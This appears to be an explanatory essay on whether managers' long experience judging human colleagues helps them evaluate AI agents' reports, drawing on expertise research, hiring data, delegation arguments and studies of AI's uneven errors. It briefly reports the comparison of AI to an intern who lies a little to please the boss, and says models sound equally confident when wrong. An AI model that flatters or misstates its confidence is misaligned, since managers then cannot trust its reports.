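# Does long professional experience help managers evaluate AI systems?

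## What professional judgement is and when experience makes it reliable

Professional judgement is the ability, built by long practice, to assess work or people without applying explicit rules. Managers use it whenever they approve something they did not make. Some of what they approve now comes from AI systems, and people disagree about how much of the judgement managers formed by assessing human colleagues still applies to it.

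Suppose a manager with thirty years in logistics receives a report by a junior colleague recommending that the company close a warehouse. The report is clearly written, its tables add up and its conclusion follows from them. The manager notices that the savings look high for a site of that size, and that the report leaves out the penalty for ending the lease early. She also knows that her colleague is careful with figures, dislikes phoning landlords and writes more smoothly when he is unsure. She asks him about the lease and learns most of what she needs to know from how long he takes to answer.

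Suppose the same twelve pages come from an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. The savings still look high and the lease penalty is still missing. But the prose is equally smooth on every page, and the reply to her question arrives within seconds whether it is right or wrong.

With the junior colleague, she drew on two kinds of knowledge. Knowledge of the work, or domain expertise, means knowing what a correct and useful result looks like in a given field, and it is how she spotted the lease. Knowledge of people means knowing how workers are motivated, how they signal competence and how they typically fail. She used it to choose her question and interpret the pause. She learned both on the same job, from the same stream of reports, so she has probably never had much reason to ask which one a given doubt came from.

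### Intuition as recognition

The standard account of when to trust such doubts is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition works, while Daniel Kahneman had studied professionals whose intuition fails. They set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. Both accept Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. A chess master does this with perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 familiar patterns. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can recognise infections this way, sometimes before the blood test comes back positive. When researchers first asked the nurses how they did it, they could not explain. Interviews about particular cases eventually identified the cues, a few of which were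 the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Klein's own evidence came from interviews with fire officers. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), interviewers asked 26 firefighters, with 23 years' experience on average, to go back over a difficult incident, usually one from the past year. The interviewers identified 156 points at which the officer could have acted differently. They found any sign that the officer had compared options side by side at fewer than 12% of these points. At over 80%, the officer had recognised a familiar type of situation and gone straight to the action that fits it. The officers rarely felt that they were making a choice. Interviews after the event can show how commanders decide but not whether their decisions were good, and the study did not try to score them.

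The argument that fire commanders' intuitions are good rests on where the commanders learned. Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the person must have had a proper chance to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A burning building very likely shows early signs that it is about to collapse, and a commander who misreads a floor finds out within minutes. Quick feedback can still mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease he was predicting.

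According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have generally agreed since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists, but only under identifiable conditions.

The long-range political forecaster is the usual example of someone who lacks those conditions. A forecast about a country's next ten years takes ten years to score, and by then the forecaster can explain almost any result. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' political forecasts over many years. His main finding, as he put it in the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, was that events the experts considered 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. Collins writes in a review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, that the experts averaged twelve years in their field, but those with more experience did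 not forecast better. Knowing the subject raised the experts' confidence more than their accuracy.

Kahneman and Klein's further claim that long-term political forecasting is impossible now looks too strong. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare nuclear weapons, and which would see their borders change, over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The score was the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gets 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference that was not significant. The samples were tiny, as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge, with four nuclear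 specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Still, specialists had a real advantage on one slow-moving question and none on another that looks similar, and it would have been hard to predict which question they would do better on.

### Why the skill stops and the confidence doesn't

In psychology, transfer means applying a skill learned in one setting to a different one. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) illustrates near transfer, which occurs between closely related tasks, with someone who knows Samsung phones learning to use an iPhone, or a driver getting into an unfamiliar car. Far transfer occurs between loosely related fields, as when people hope that learning Latin will improve a pupil's mathematics. An old theory holds that transfer depends on how many elements the two tasks share, which would make near transfer common and far transfer rare.

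The evidence mostly fits the theory. Sala and Gobet pooled experiments in which children and adolescents learned chess or music, or did working-memory drills, and were then tested on other things. Music lessons seemed to raise other abilities by a quarter of a standard deviation when the comparison group did nothing, but by only 0.03 when it did another absorbing activity. Working-memory drills improved performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 of a standard deviation, but improved hardly anything else. A later review of reviews, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues' *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, reports the same limit. However, *Near and far transfer: Is music special?* reanalysed a later Sala and Gobet dataset and found a significant effect of music training.

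None of these studies tested managers. They tested whether training makes people cleverer in general, and a good reviewer of human reports could be a good reviewer of AI reports even if it does not. For a manager, the studies raise the question of how much the two tasks have in common. They are nearly the same if she checks the report's contents, since freight costs and lease terms do not depend on who wrote them, but they may have very little in common if she judges the report by its author.

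Skill at one task can also fail to transfer to another within the same profession. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal. Auditors who are good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices may do much less well with softer evidence such as signs of fraud. A financial analyst may be able to judge whether a firm will sell its products but not whether its shares are underpriced. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

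Skilled people cannot feel where their skill ends. According to Kahneman and Klein, a correct intuition feels no different from a wrong one. Confidence depends largely on how well the available information fits together, and much less on how good it is, so people tend to be too sure of judgements based on thin but consistent evidence. Some professions do seem to know their limits. Engineers and weather forecasters often decline questions outside their competence, and Kahneman and Klein link this to clear feedback and direct consequences for error. Where feedback on failure is late, sparse and ambiguous, experience leads to overconfidence instead. People are therefore probably especially prone to trust a fluent, coherent report too much, regardless of who or what produced it.

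### Judging people

Long experience has a mixed record of teaching managers to judge people. The psychologist James Shanteau sorted occupations by whether their experienced members show real skill, and Kahneman and Klein reproduce his lists. Livestock judges, test pilots and accountants did well, while personnel selectors, stockbrokers and court judges did poorly. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and left each conversation convinced that he knew how the candidate would turn out. He continued to feel that certainty even after the training school's statistics showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing.

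The largest modern test comes from hiring. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied fifteen firms that filled low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test for applicants at different times in different places. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Recruiters saw the colour and could ignore it.

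Because the test was introduced at different times, Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it. They measured quality mainly by how long people stayed, a sensible measure in a trade where workers spent their first weeks in paid training and the median worker left after 99 days. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

They then looked at overrides across 445 managers and about 91,000 hires made after testing began. An override meant, for example, hiring a yellow applicant while a green one from the same pool went without a job. On average, managers did this at 22% of the highest rate their applicant pools allowed. Managers who overrode more ended up with worse workers, and an override rate one standard deviation higher went with tenures 6 to 7% shorter. If managers had overridden only when they had picked up something real in the interview, those who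 overrode most should have ended up with better workers.

To check whether these managers had simply faced weak green applicants, Hoffman and colleagues compared the people hired as overrides with higher-scoring applicants from the same pool whom the manager passed over and hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer than reds. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than yellows, and that estimate is uncertain. The managers did not seem to be trading longer tenure for faster work, since overriding brought no visible gain in output per hour at the firms that recorded it.

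This was not an experiment, and the data do not show job offers, so some apparent overrides may be cases where the green applicant said no. The study also did not sort managers by years of experience, so it can't show whether a thirty-year recruiter overrides more wisely than a new one. The recruiters judged strangers and generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they mostly missed the feedback that firefighters get on the fireground. The logistics manager has read her junior colleague's reports for years and seen which ones turned out to be wrong. She may well judge him much better than a recruiter judges an applicant, but if so, it is because she got that feedback, and her skill is in judging him and people like him.

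### How a language model learns to write the report

The AI agent in the example runs on a language model, a program that produces text, and the model's history is nothing like the junior colleague's. Developers begin with a very large set of adjustable numbers and an enormous body of text. The program repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and after each attempt the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragment more probable. With enough text, this produces a system that can plausibly continue almost any document, including a report on warehouse closures. In a second stage, the model produces answers or attempts whole tasks, and each attempt receives a score from human raters, from another model that has learned to imitate their ratings, or from an automatic check such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The procedure adjusts the numbers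 again to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This score, called the training reward, influences the model's behaviour partly as pay, reputation and fear of dismissal influence an employee's. But it acts by changing the model during training, and the finished model has no salary or career at stake when it writes the report.

### Where the views part

On one view, a manager's skill carries over to AI agents because handing work to an agent is still delegation. Someone has to say what is wanted, decide how much to check, and recognise a poor result, and people who have done this with staff for decades start with an advantage.

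Others think that experience misleads a manager who evaluates AI systems. She has learned which errors occur together in human work. For example, a person who gets the hard part right has usually got the easy part right too, so she checks the easy part less. If AI errors follow a different pattern, her experience will make her confident while she checks the wrong parts.

A third position distinguishes her experience in judging what a document says from her experience in judging the person who wrote it. On this view, her knowledge of freight and leases remains as valuable as before, perhaps more so, while her seniority and her feel for colleagues are of little use.

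These positions make different predictions on four questions. The first is whether a manager can still reason from what an author stood to gain when that author is an AI shaped by training rewards. The second is whether experienced reviewers find more of the faults in AI output than inexperienced ones do. The third is whether organisations' existing checks, such as second signatures, audits and separated duties, can stop an AI's failings when people designed them around human ones. The fourth is whether working with AI gives a manager feedback prompt and clear enough to build new intuitions, or leaves her more like the political forecaster, who grows more confident each year but no more accurate.

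## The view that managing AI draws on the same skills as managing people

Managers have always delegated work they had no time for or couldn't do, then decided whether to accept the result. People who think this skill carries over to AI argue that an AI agent changes who does the work but leaves the rest of the manager's job much the same. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, makes a detailed case for this view. In Penn Today's *A Wharton professor says AI is like an 'intern'*, he compares AI to an intern who lies a little to keep the boss happy, a kind of employee most managers have met.

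Mollick's main evidence is a class in which he asked students to create a startup in four days, described in *Management as AI superpower*, a January 2026 post in his newsletter One Useful Thing. Most of the students came from the executive MBA programme and were also working as doctors, managers or company leaders. Few had ever written code. They built prototypes with Claude Code and Google Antigravity, which write software from plain-language instructions, and used chatbots for the market research, financial models and pitches. Most of the prototypes had a working core feature. Mollick, who has taught entrepreneurship for about fifteen years, estimates that these students got ten times as far in a couple of days as earlier classes got in a semester without AI.

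He thinks the students did so well because they had spent years learning to scope problems in their own fields, define what they wanted delivered and recognise when a financial model or a medical report was wrong. He does not credit his teaching or any knowledge they had of AI.

The class had no comparison group, though. Mollick compared it with his memory of students who had no AI, so the tools could account for the whole improvement. To find out what experience added, he would have needed to give recent college graduates the same software and the same four days. A startup prototype is also an easy thing to make with AI, because the goal can change. Mollick points out that AI does very well when the user needs nothing specific, and he got a complete adventure game with artwork from a single prompt. His students could change direction whenever the AI produced something other than what they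 had planned, and he counts the ease of doing so among the benefits. A manager who needs to know whether to close a particular warehouse can't switch to a different question when the AI fails to answer that one.

### Writing the brief

When someone needs a specific result, Mollick thinks they face the old problem of conveying an intention to whoever has to carry it out. Most professions have a document for this. Software developers write product requirements, which set out what a program must do before anyone builds it. Film directors use shot lists. The US Marines use a five-paragraph order that covers situation, mission, execution, administration and command. Mollick reports that all of these work remarkably well as instructions to an AI. He thinks this is because they all state the goal and the reason for it, the limits of the worker's authority, what counts as finished, what to hand over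 along the way, and what to check before reporting back.

The logistics manager could also write down what she expects of any report on closing a site. Her list would include the cost of ending the lease early, and the agent's report would then probably cover it.

Some experimental evidence supports briefing AI carefully. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built a test for OpenAI from real work in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and others in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by the AI and a human expert. The researchers also tried prompts cut to 42% of their original length, which left out details such as where to find particular data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on these, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

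This advantage may not last. One reader replied to Mollick's post that Claude Code can ask its user multiple-choice questions until it has enough information for a full brief. The manager would then need to know the answers but not which questions to ask, and knowing what to ask is a large part of what experience is supposed to teach.

### When delegating pays

Mollick also offers a way to decide what to delegate, using three variables. Human baseline time is how long the task would take the manager herself. Probability of success is the chance that one attempt by the AI meets her standard. AI process time is what she spends on requesting the work, waiting for it and checking it. Suppose she tries the AI once and does the job herself if the result is poor. She pays the process time every time, and the baseline time only after a failure. On average, then:

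time saved = (probability of success × human baseline time) − AI process time

If a one-hour task takes half an hour to check, using AI saves time only if it succeeds more than half the time. A ten-hour task with three hours of process time breaks even at a 30% success rate.

Mollick's main example is a seven-hour task with a 72% chance of success and an hour of checking. He says the manager would save about three hours. Seven hours times 0.72 is just over five, so subtracting an hour of checking leaves about four. The saving would be three hours if the manager spent two hours in total, for instance because writing the request also took an hour. Three hours also fits the times that Patwardhan and colleagues recorded. Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and reviewers took 109 minutes to assess it, which at a 72% success rate gives a saving of 182 minutes.

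The 72% is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, tied with or beat a human expert. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives 70.9% for one version and 74.1% for a stronger one. Counting only clear wins, the figures were 49.8% and 60.0%. Patwardhan and colleagues count only wins when they estimate time saved, and on that basis the two versions would save about an hour and a half and a little over two hours. Counting ties seems fairer, since most managers would accept work as good as an expert's. They might also accept some of the work that lost. When a new set of experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human's, though about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic".

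Newer models do better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports a rate of 84.9% wins or ties for an April 2026 model, which would raise the saving to almost four hours. By November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* was reporting results on a successor test with longer and more complex projects. As success rates rise, checking takes up more of the remaining time. At 84.9%, the average task would take 170 minutes of human time, including 109 minutes of review. This may be the best argument for experience in the calculation, because someone who could check reliably in half the time would be very valuable.

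The formula also makes long tasks look like the best ones to delegate, even though the models in GDPval did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse as tasks got longer. Patwardhan and colleagues did not count the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Their expert judges agreed with one another on only 71% of comparisons, so whether an attempt counts as a success depends partly on who judges it. The formula assumes that the reviewer always recognises a failure.

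The probability of success is also the variable a manager is least likely to know. She can estimate the baseline time because she has done the task, and she could estimate her junior colleague's chance of success because she has read his reports for years. But Mollick concedes that nobody reliably knows in advance which complex tasks an AI will do well, so her experience with people does little to help her estimate the AI's chance of success until she has watched it work.

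Mollick suggests improving the odds by giving better instructions, giving better feedback and making results quicker to check, and he says that subject expertise helps with all three. He made a similar point in December 2024, which Willison reposted on his weblog, that AI is most useful where people can already spot its mistakes. Much of what Mollick calls management is therefore knowledge of the work. If some of his students could see that a medical report was wrong, it was presumably because they were doctors.

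### Senior staff and teams of agents

In *Mid-career to senior workers could have an important AI advantage* (University of Sydney, 2025), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue that decades of briefing junior colleagues and freelancers teach people to state the context of a job. A junior in an advertising agency might ask an AI for copy for a sustainability campaign, while a seasoned account director would name the kind of client, the audience, the manufacturing process to emphasise and the tone to avoid. Riemer and Peter also report that experienced workers are often much better at judging the AI's output. The head of a South American creative agency told them that senior staff keep re-prompting until they have the right solution, but juniors copy the first answer and think they have finished.

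Their evidence comes from interviews with senior leaders, so it is largely senior people's opinions of senior people. Nobody gave the two groups the same task and scored the results. The chief executive's remark can still be tested, and it is plausible because a junior who doesn't know what good copy looks like has no reason to try again. Riemer and Peter acknowledge that some research suggests lower-skilled workers gain more from AI on straightforward tasks.

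Some people who teach executives don't rely solely on their students' existing scepticism. In AACSB's *Teaching Executives to Use—and Challenge—AI* (2025), an instructor at the SP Jain School of Global Management describes an executive MBA course in which students must challenge and rework an AI's analysis of a complex scenario. The exercise responds to a concern that AI can make students more productive while weakening their critical thinking, unless the course is structured to prevent this.

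Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, and Nathan Sanders extend the argument to teams of agents in *AI & Humans*, a January 2026 essay on the blog Schneier on Security. Their main example is Claude Research, a system by the AI company Anthropic in which a lead agent divides up a question, gives the parts to other agents and combines what they find. Anthropic learned that the agents need a clear objective, a description of the output, guidance on which tools to use, and boundaries. Without a clear objective and format, they may return material that is irrelevant or doesn't fit together. Schneier and Sanders think these instructions read like a classic training manual on delegation. They see the same resemblance in two other lessons: agents should learn from a first attempt and try again, and they should share results directly through common files so that the lead agent does not become a bottleneck.

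They suggest that the resemblance comes from training. Developers used human feedback to shape the models, so techniques that work on people may well work on the models too. They grant that AI mistakes can be bizarre. They also say that the techniques of empathic managers apply to AI, even though the concept of empathy doesn't.

In Claude Research, however, the lead agent is itself a model, Anthropic's Opus, which directs copies of a cheaper model, Sonnet. If Opus, which has no professional experience, can delegate well once engineers have written the lessons down, those lessons don't seem to require decades of practice. Anthropic also attributed 80% of the difference in performance between such systems to the amount of computing they used. Dividing up the work is one way to use more computing, so skill in delegation may account for part of that 80%, but the figure is little reason to think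 that management skill decides the outcome.

Mollick calls the skills "management 101" and thinks many people either have them or can learn them. This is encouraging for managers in general, but it counts against the claim that long experience gives an advantage. A five-paragraph order is a set of explicit rules, which professional judgement does not need.

### Leading people and leading AI

The best evidence that skill at managing people goes together with skill at managing AI comes from a laboratory experiment. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, asked 249 people to lead teams of three followers through a series of puzzles. Each led six human teams and six AI teams, with a day or two between the two sets. About half started with the human teams and half with the AI teams, to even out the effects of practice. The AI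 followers ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old.

The puzzles were hidden profiles, a standard tool for studying group decisions. Each member holds some clues that everyone has and some that nobody else has, and no one can solve the puzzle alone. In one puzzle, the team had to identify a strange fish and the virus infecting it, with five possible answers to each question. Some clues ruled out an answer, such as a report that the fish had no yellow spots, while others were irrelevant, such as a note on why greenfish migrate. Followers could exchange messages only with the leader, who had to question them, track the time and combine the clues. Because the clues sometimes left two or more answers possible, the leader then divided 100 points among the five answers according to how likely each one was. The closer the points came to the correct split, the higher the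 score.

Leaders made a large difference. Those one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, while those one standard deviation below solved 10% and answered almost as if guessing. Weidmann and colleagues randomly assigned each leader to several human teams, so one good group could not explain why a leader's teams kept doing well.

The main result is that leaders who scored higher with humans also tended to score higher with AI. The correlation was 0.67 in the raw scores and 0.81 after correcting for measurement error, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

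The correction adjusts for luck. Six puzzles measure anyone's skill only roughly, since a leader may misread a clue or get an unhelpful follower. Luck with the human teams is unrelated to luck with the AI teams, so it makes the two sets of scores look less closely related than the underlying skills are. To adjust for this, statisticians estimate each test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. They then divide the raw correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If both tests had a reliability of 0.83, for example, the corrected correlation would be 0.67 ÷ 0.83, or 0.81. This figure estimates how closely the two skills are related. An employer who used the AI test to predict someone's score on the human one would still have to rely on the raw correlation of 0.67.

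Some of this correlation could reflect cleverness or fast typing, which help a leader whether the followers are people or AI. To account for this, Weidmann and colleagues tested the leaders beforehand on typing, general problem-solving and similar puzzles that they solved alone. After controlling for these hard skills, the correlation was 0.69 (0.52 raw). Puzzle-solving ability may still explain part of it, because short tests measure such skills imperfectly, but a substantial link remains.

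Successful leaders also behaved in much the same way with both kinds of team. They asked more questions, had more back-and-forth and said "we" and "us" more often, while the number of words they wrote made no clear difference. They were also better at reading emotions in AI-generated images of faces, even when the followers had no faces. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes work by Riedl and Weidmann that fits this pattern. They separated people's ability to solve problems alone from their ability to solve them with an AI, and found that theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or intends, predicted how well people solved problems with an AI.

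### From leading a team to judging its work

This result supports the view that managerial skill carries over, but it concerns only part of what the logistics manager does. The clues in the puzzles were reliable, and the game gave followers no reason to withhold or distort them. The AI followers had instructions much like those for the human participants, so they were also there to cooperate. Leaders had to sort relevant clues from irrelevant ones, but a leader who believed everything the followers said would have lost little. When the manager asks about the lease, she is doing what the good leaders did, and the experiment suggests that the habit will serve her well with an AI. She then has to decide whether to believe the answer. The puzzles did not test that, and they did not require anyone to approve a finished piece of work that might be wrong.

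Positive emotion in a leader's messages seemed to matter less with AI teams than with human teams. Of the five communication measures, it had the strongest association with scores in human teams, where leaders one standard deviation more positive than average scored about 0.25 of a standard deviation higher. With AI teams the figure was 0.12, which was not statistically significant. Both estimates are rough, so the gap between them is uncertain, but Weidmann and colleagues also conclude that emotion played a smaller role with AI. Some leaders said that strong human followers were better to work with because they filtered the information and occasionally suggested a better approach to the puzzle.

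The experiment shows that people who are good at leading humans are usually good at leading AI, but it provides no evidence that long experience made them good at either. If decades of practice built this skill, older leaders should have tended to do better, but leadership skill did not vary with age or education on either test. Age is only a rough guide to how long someone has managed people, and the leaders were 37 or 38 on average.

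Willingness to lead AI teams is also a poor guide to who will do it well. People who overrated their own performance were keener to lead both AI teams (a correlation of 0.29) and human teams (0.27). Leaders who judged their own performance accurately tended to get better results from their teams, although with AI teams the link was weak enough to be chance. A company that asked for volunteers to manage its AI agents would probably get a disproportionate number of overconfident people.

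## The view that AI makes mistakes experience with people does not prepare you for

A year before they likened briefing AI agents to delegating to staff, Schneier and Sanders warned that AI goes wrong in ways people are not used to. In their January 2025 essay *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, they argue that weirdness, rather than frequency or severity, sets AI mistakes apart.

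Most people learn from ordinary life roughly where others will make mistakes. Human mistakes tend to cluster at the edge of what someone knows, so a person who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. People make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. They also tend to know when a question is beyond them, and someone who is bad at calculus will often answer a calculus question with "I don't know". Schneier and Sanders think that language models follow none of these patterns. On their account, a model's mistakes are spread fairly evenly across everything it can write about, so it may be as likely to write that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong. It also sounds equally confident in both cases, partly because of what is rewarded in training.

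The logistics manager uses these patterns when she reads her junior colleague's work. She looks hardest at topics that are new to him, at anything he finished late on a Friday, and at the sentences where he hedges. If Schneier and Sanders are right, these patterns won't help her decide where to look in the agent's report. They write that in a business setting, it isn't enough to see that a model understands what makes a product profitable, and the user also has to be sure that it won't forget what money is.

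The essay relies on examples and gives no counts. Its best-known examples, chatbots that told people to eat rocks or put glue on pizza, come from models that are now well out of date. But its main idea is precise enough to test.

### Inferring the easy part from the hard part

Suppose the report contains a complex forecast of freight costs for twelve depots. The manager works through it and finds it correct. The report also adds up the rents for those depots, which is far simpler, so she assumes the addition is right and skims it.

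Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call the reasoning behind this assumption the Ability Model. In this model, each worker has a single level of ability in a field and each task has a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Success on a hard task is therefore strong evidence of high ability, because weak workers rarely manage it, and failure on an easy task is strong evidence of low ability, because able workers rarely fail at one.

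Some invented numbers show how much this is worth to her. Say that half of all junior analysts are able and half are weak. The able ones get a forecast like this right 80% of the time and the addition right 98% of the time. For the weak ones the figures are 20% and 70%. Before she reads anything, the chance that the addition is right is 84%, halfway between 98% and 70%. Able analysts produce four out of every five correct forecasts, so once she has found the forecast correct, the chance that she is dealing with an able analyst rises from 50% to 80%. The chance that the addition is right is then:

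0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 70% = 92.4%

The risk of a mistake in the addition has dropped from 16% to under 8%, so she can reasonably check it about half as carefully.

Suppose an AI agent also gets the addition right 84% of the time, whether or not it got the forecast right. After she checks the forecast, the chance of an error in the addition is still 16%. If she relaxes as she would with a person, she cuts her checking in half without any reduction in risk.

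She judged the agent's ability from its forecast, then inferred from that ability that it could add correctly. That reasoning works only if the same ability produces both results and the agent finds tasks difficult in the same order as people do. Both assumptions are usually safe with human analysts, since nearly everyone learns to add long before they learn to forecast freight costs. A language model learned both from the same text and did not have to master one before the other.

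Researchers use the word "jaggedness" to describe how an AI fails at things people find easy and succeeds at things they find hard. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) trace the image to a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" because GPT-4 did well on some tasks and badly on others that looked similar. On a task beyond the frontier, management consultants could do worse with GPT-4 than without it.

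### What people expect of an AI

Dreyfuss and Raux wanted to know whether people apply the Ability Model to an AI that doesn't fit it. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. They gave the same questions to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, against 67% for the average person, but it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty, so how hard people found a question barely helped predict whether ChatGPT would get it right.

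Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. As questions got harder for humans, expectations of ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as expectations of a person, though they should barely have fallen. Participants then saw how ChatGPT had done on one other question. They reasoned as the manager did about the rents, losing more confidence after a failure on an easy question than on a hard one, and gaining more after a success on a hard question.

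Dreyfuss and Raux ran a further experiment to test whether feedback would correct the mistake. Participants chose between a human and an AI 60 times and learned after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. People got 78% right on the half of the tasks that were easy for them and 23% right on the half that were hard. The AI got 66% right on both halves, so the best policy was to use people for the easy tasks and the AI for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, and 55% found the best policy. When the researchers presented the same AI as an impersonal black box, 15% ended up using it for everything, and 73% found the best policy.

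Getting this wrong reduced the number of successes only modestly. Over ten tasks of each kind, the best policy yields about 14 successes on average, the AI alone about 13, and people alone about 10. Someone who over-trusted the AI here still did much better than someone who refused to use it.

The same habit can also make people give up on a good system. Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting, gives mostly useful answers but sometimes misreads the question. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents and expectant parents real conversations in which it had failed. Some mistakes were stranger than others. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, answers about where to install the seat and about the best baby food are both useless, but only the second would make you doubt a human adviser. Parents who saw the stranger kind of mistake were less likely to ask for a link to the chatbot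 afterwards than those who saw the more understandable kind (39% against 49%), although other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same kind of inference over a much wider range of subjects. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 before-and-after estimates on questions from 79 tests, on subjects from law and business to logic puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one changed nobody's estimate for the other, and wrong answers tended to change estimates more than right ones.

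Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a better model can do worse in practice. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model can do everything the first can, and more. But a user who has seen it do multivariable calculus will also give it single-variable problems, and will get more wrong answers than someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic. Real models behaved a little like this. Llama-2, an open model from 2023, solved an economics question about saving and spending, then got a line of basic arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of footballers swapping positions in one puzzle but not in an almost identical one.

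To see whether this mattered overall, Vafa and colleagues estimated how much people would trust each of eight models on each question, then scored how well that trust matched the model's accuracy. The score gave more weight to wrong answers as the stakes rose. Someone who acts on an answer only when at least 99% sure it is right, for example, treats acting on a wrong answer as 99 times as bad as missing a right one. GPT-4 scored best of the eight for users who act whenever they think an answer is more likely right than wrong, but worst for users with the 99% threshold.

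The second result is weaker than it sounds, because the scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a far smaller model. With wrong answers weighted so heavily, the score is close to the average chance people would give that a wrong answer is wrong. So they would have given GPT-4's wrong answers roughly a 62% chance of being right, and Alpaca's roughly 61%. People would have trusted the wrong answers of every model in the test too much, which matters more than the ranking. The survey also covered only language models, so it can't show that people would have predicted another person's answers any better.

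He and colleagues compared how well people predict AI with how well they predict other people, although they studied choices and not mistakes. Participants made decisions about risk, waiting for money, sharing and strategy, and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Predictions were substantially more accurate when the experiment was repeated with other people as the target. This supports the view that the intuitions people use to predict each other mislead them about machines. Participants with more experience of generative AI were no better at predicting GPT-4o's choices.

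All of these models are now out of date, so a manager can't use these studies to estimate how often today's agents fail at simple things. The studies are better evidence about people, whose habits of inference probably change more slowly. But the participants were mostly members of the public recruited online, and none of the studies compared experienced managers with anyone else, so we can't tell from them whether managers project human patterns onto AI more or less than other people do. Managers might do it more because they have spent longer learning those patterns, or less because they have seen more exceptions.

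### Passing a professional exam

Employers use the Ability Model whenever they hire someone because of a qualification. An exam tests only a small sample of what a job involves, and employers assume that someone who does well on the sample can handle the rest. This works well enough for people that most modern standardised tests use a version of the model to score candidates. A pass also reflects years of study, in which the candidate learned a great deal that the exam didn't cover. And examiners leave out skills they can take for granted, such as a doctor's ability to count the people in a waiting room.

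Managers can assume that a person who has passed an MBA course can also count the letters in a word. With an AI, each assumption like this needs its own evidence. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that ChatGPT passed an MBA course in operations management but couldn't count the r's in "strawberry".

Newer models pass almost any exam of this kind. The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026) describes a reporter's test in which Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered all 74 English reading and mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, in under five minutes by its own estimate. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared twelve models on 3,076 medical questions. All twelve answered the same 47% of the questions correctly, and there were only 107 questions that every model got wrong. A newer model audited the answer key for those 107 and judged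 the official answer wrong, outdated or ambiguous in 65 cases. Since many of the remaining failures may be faults in the exam, an employer can't learn much from it about where a model is weak.

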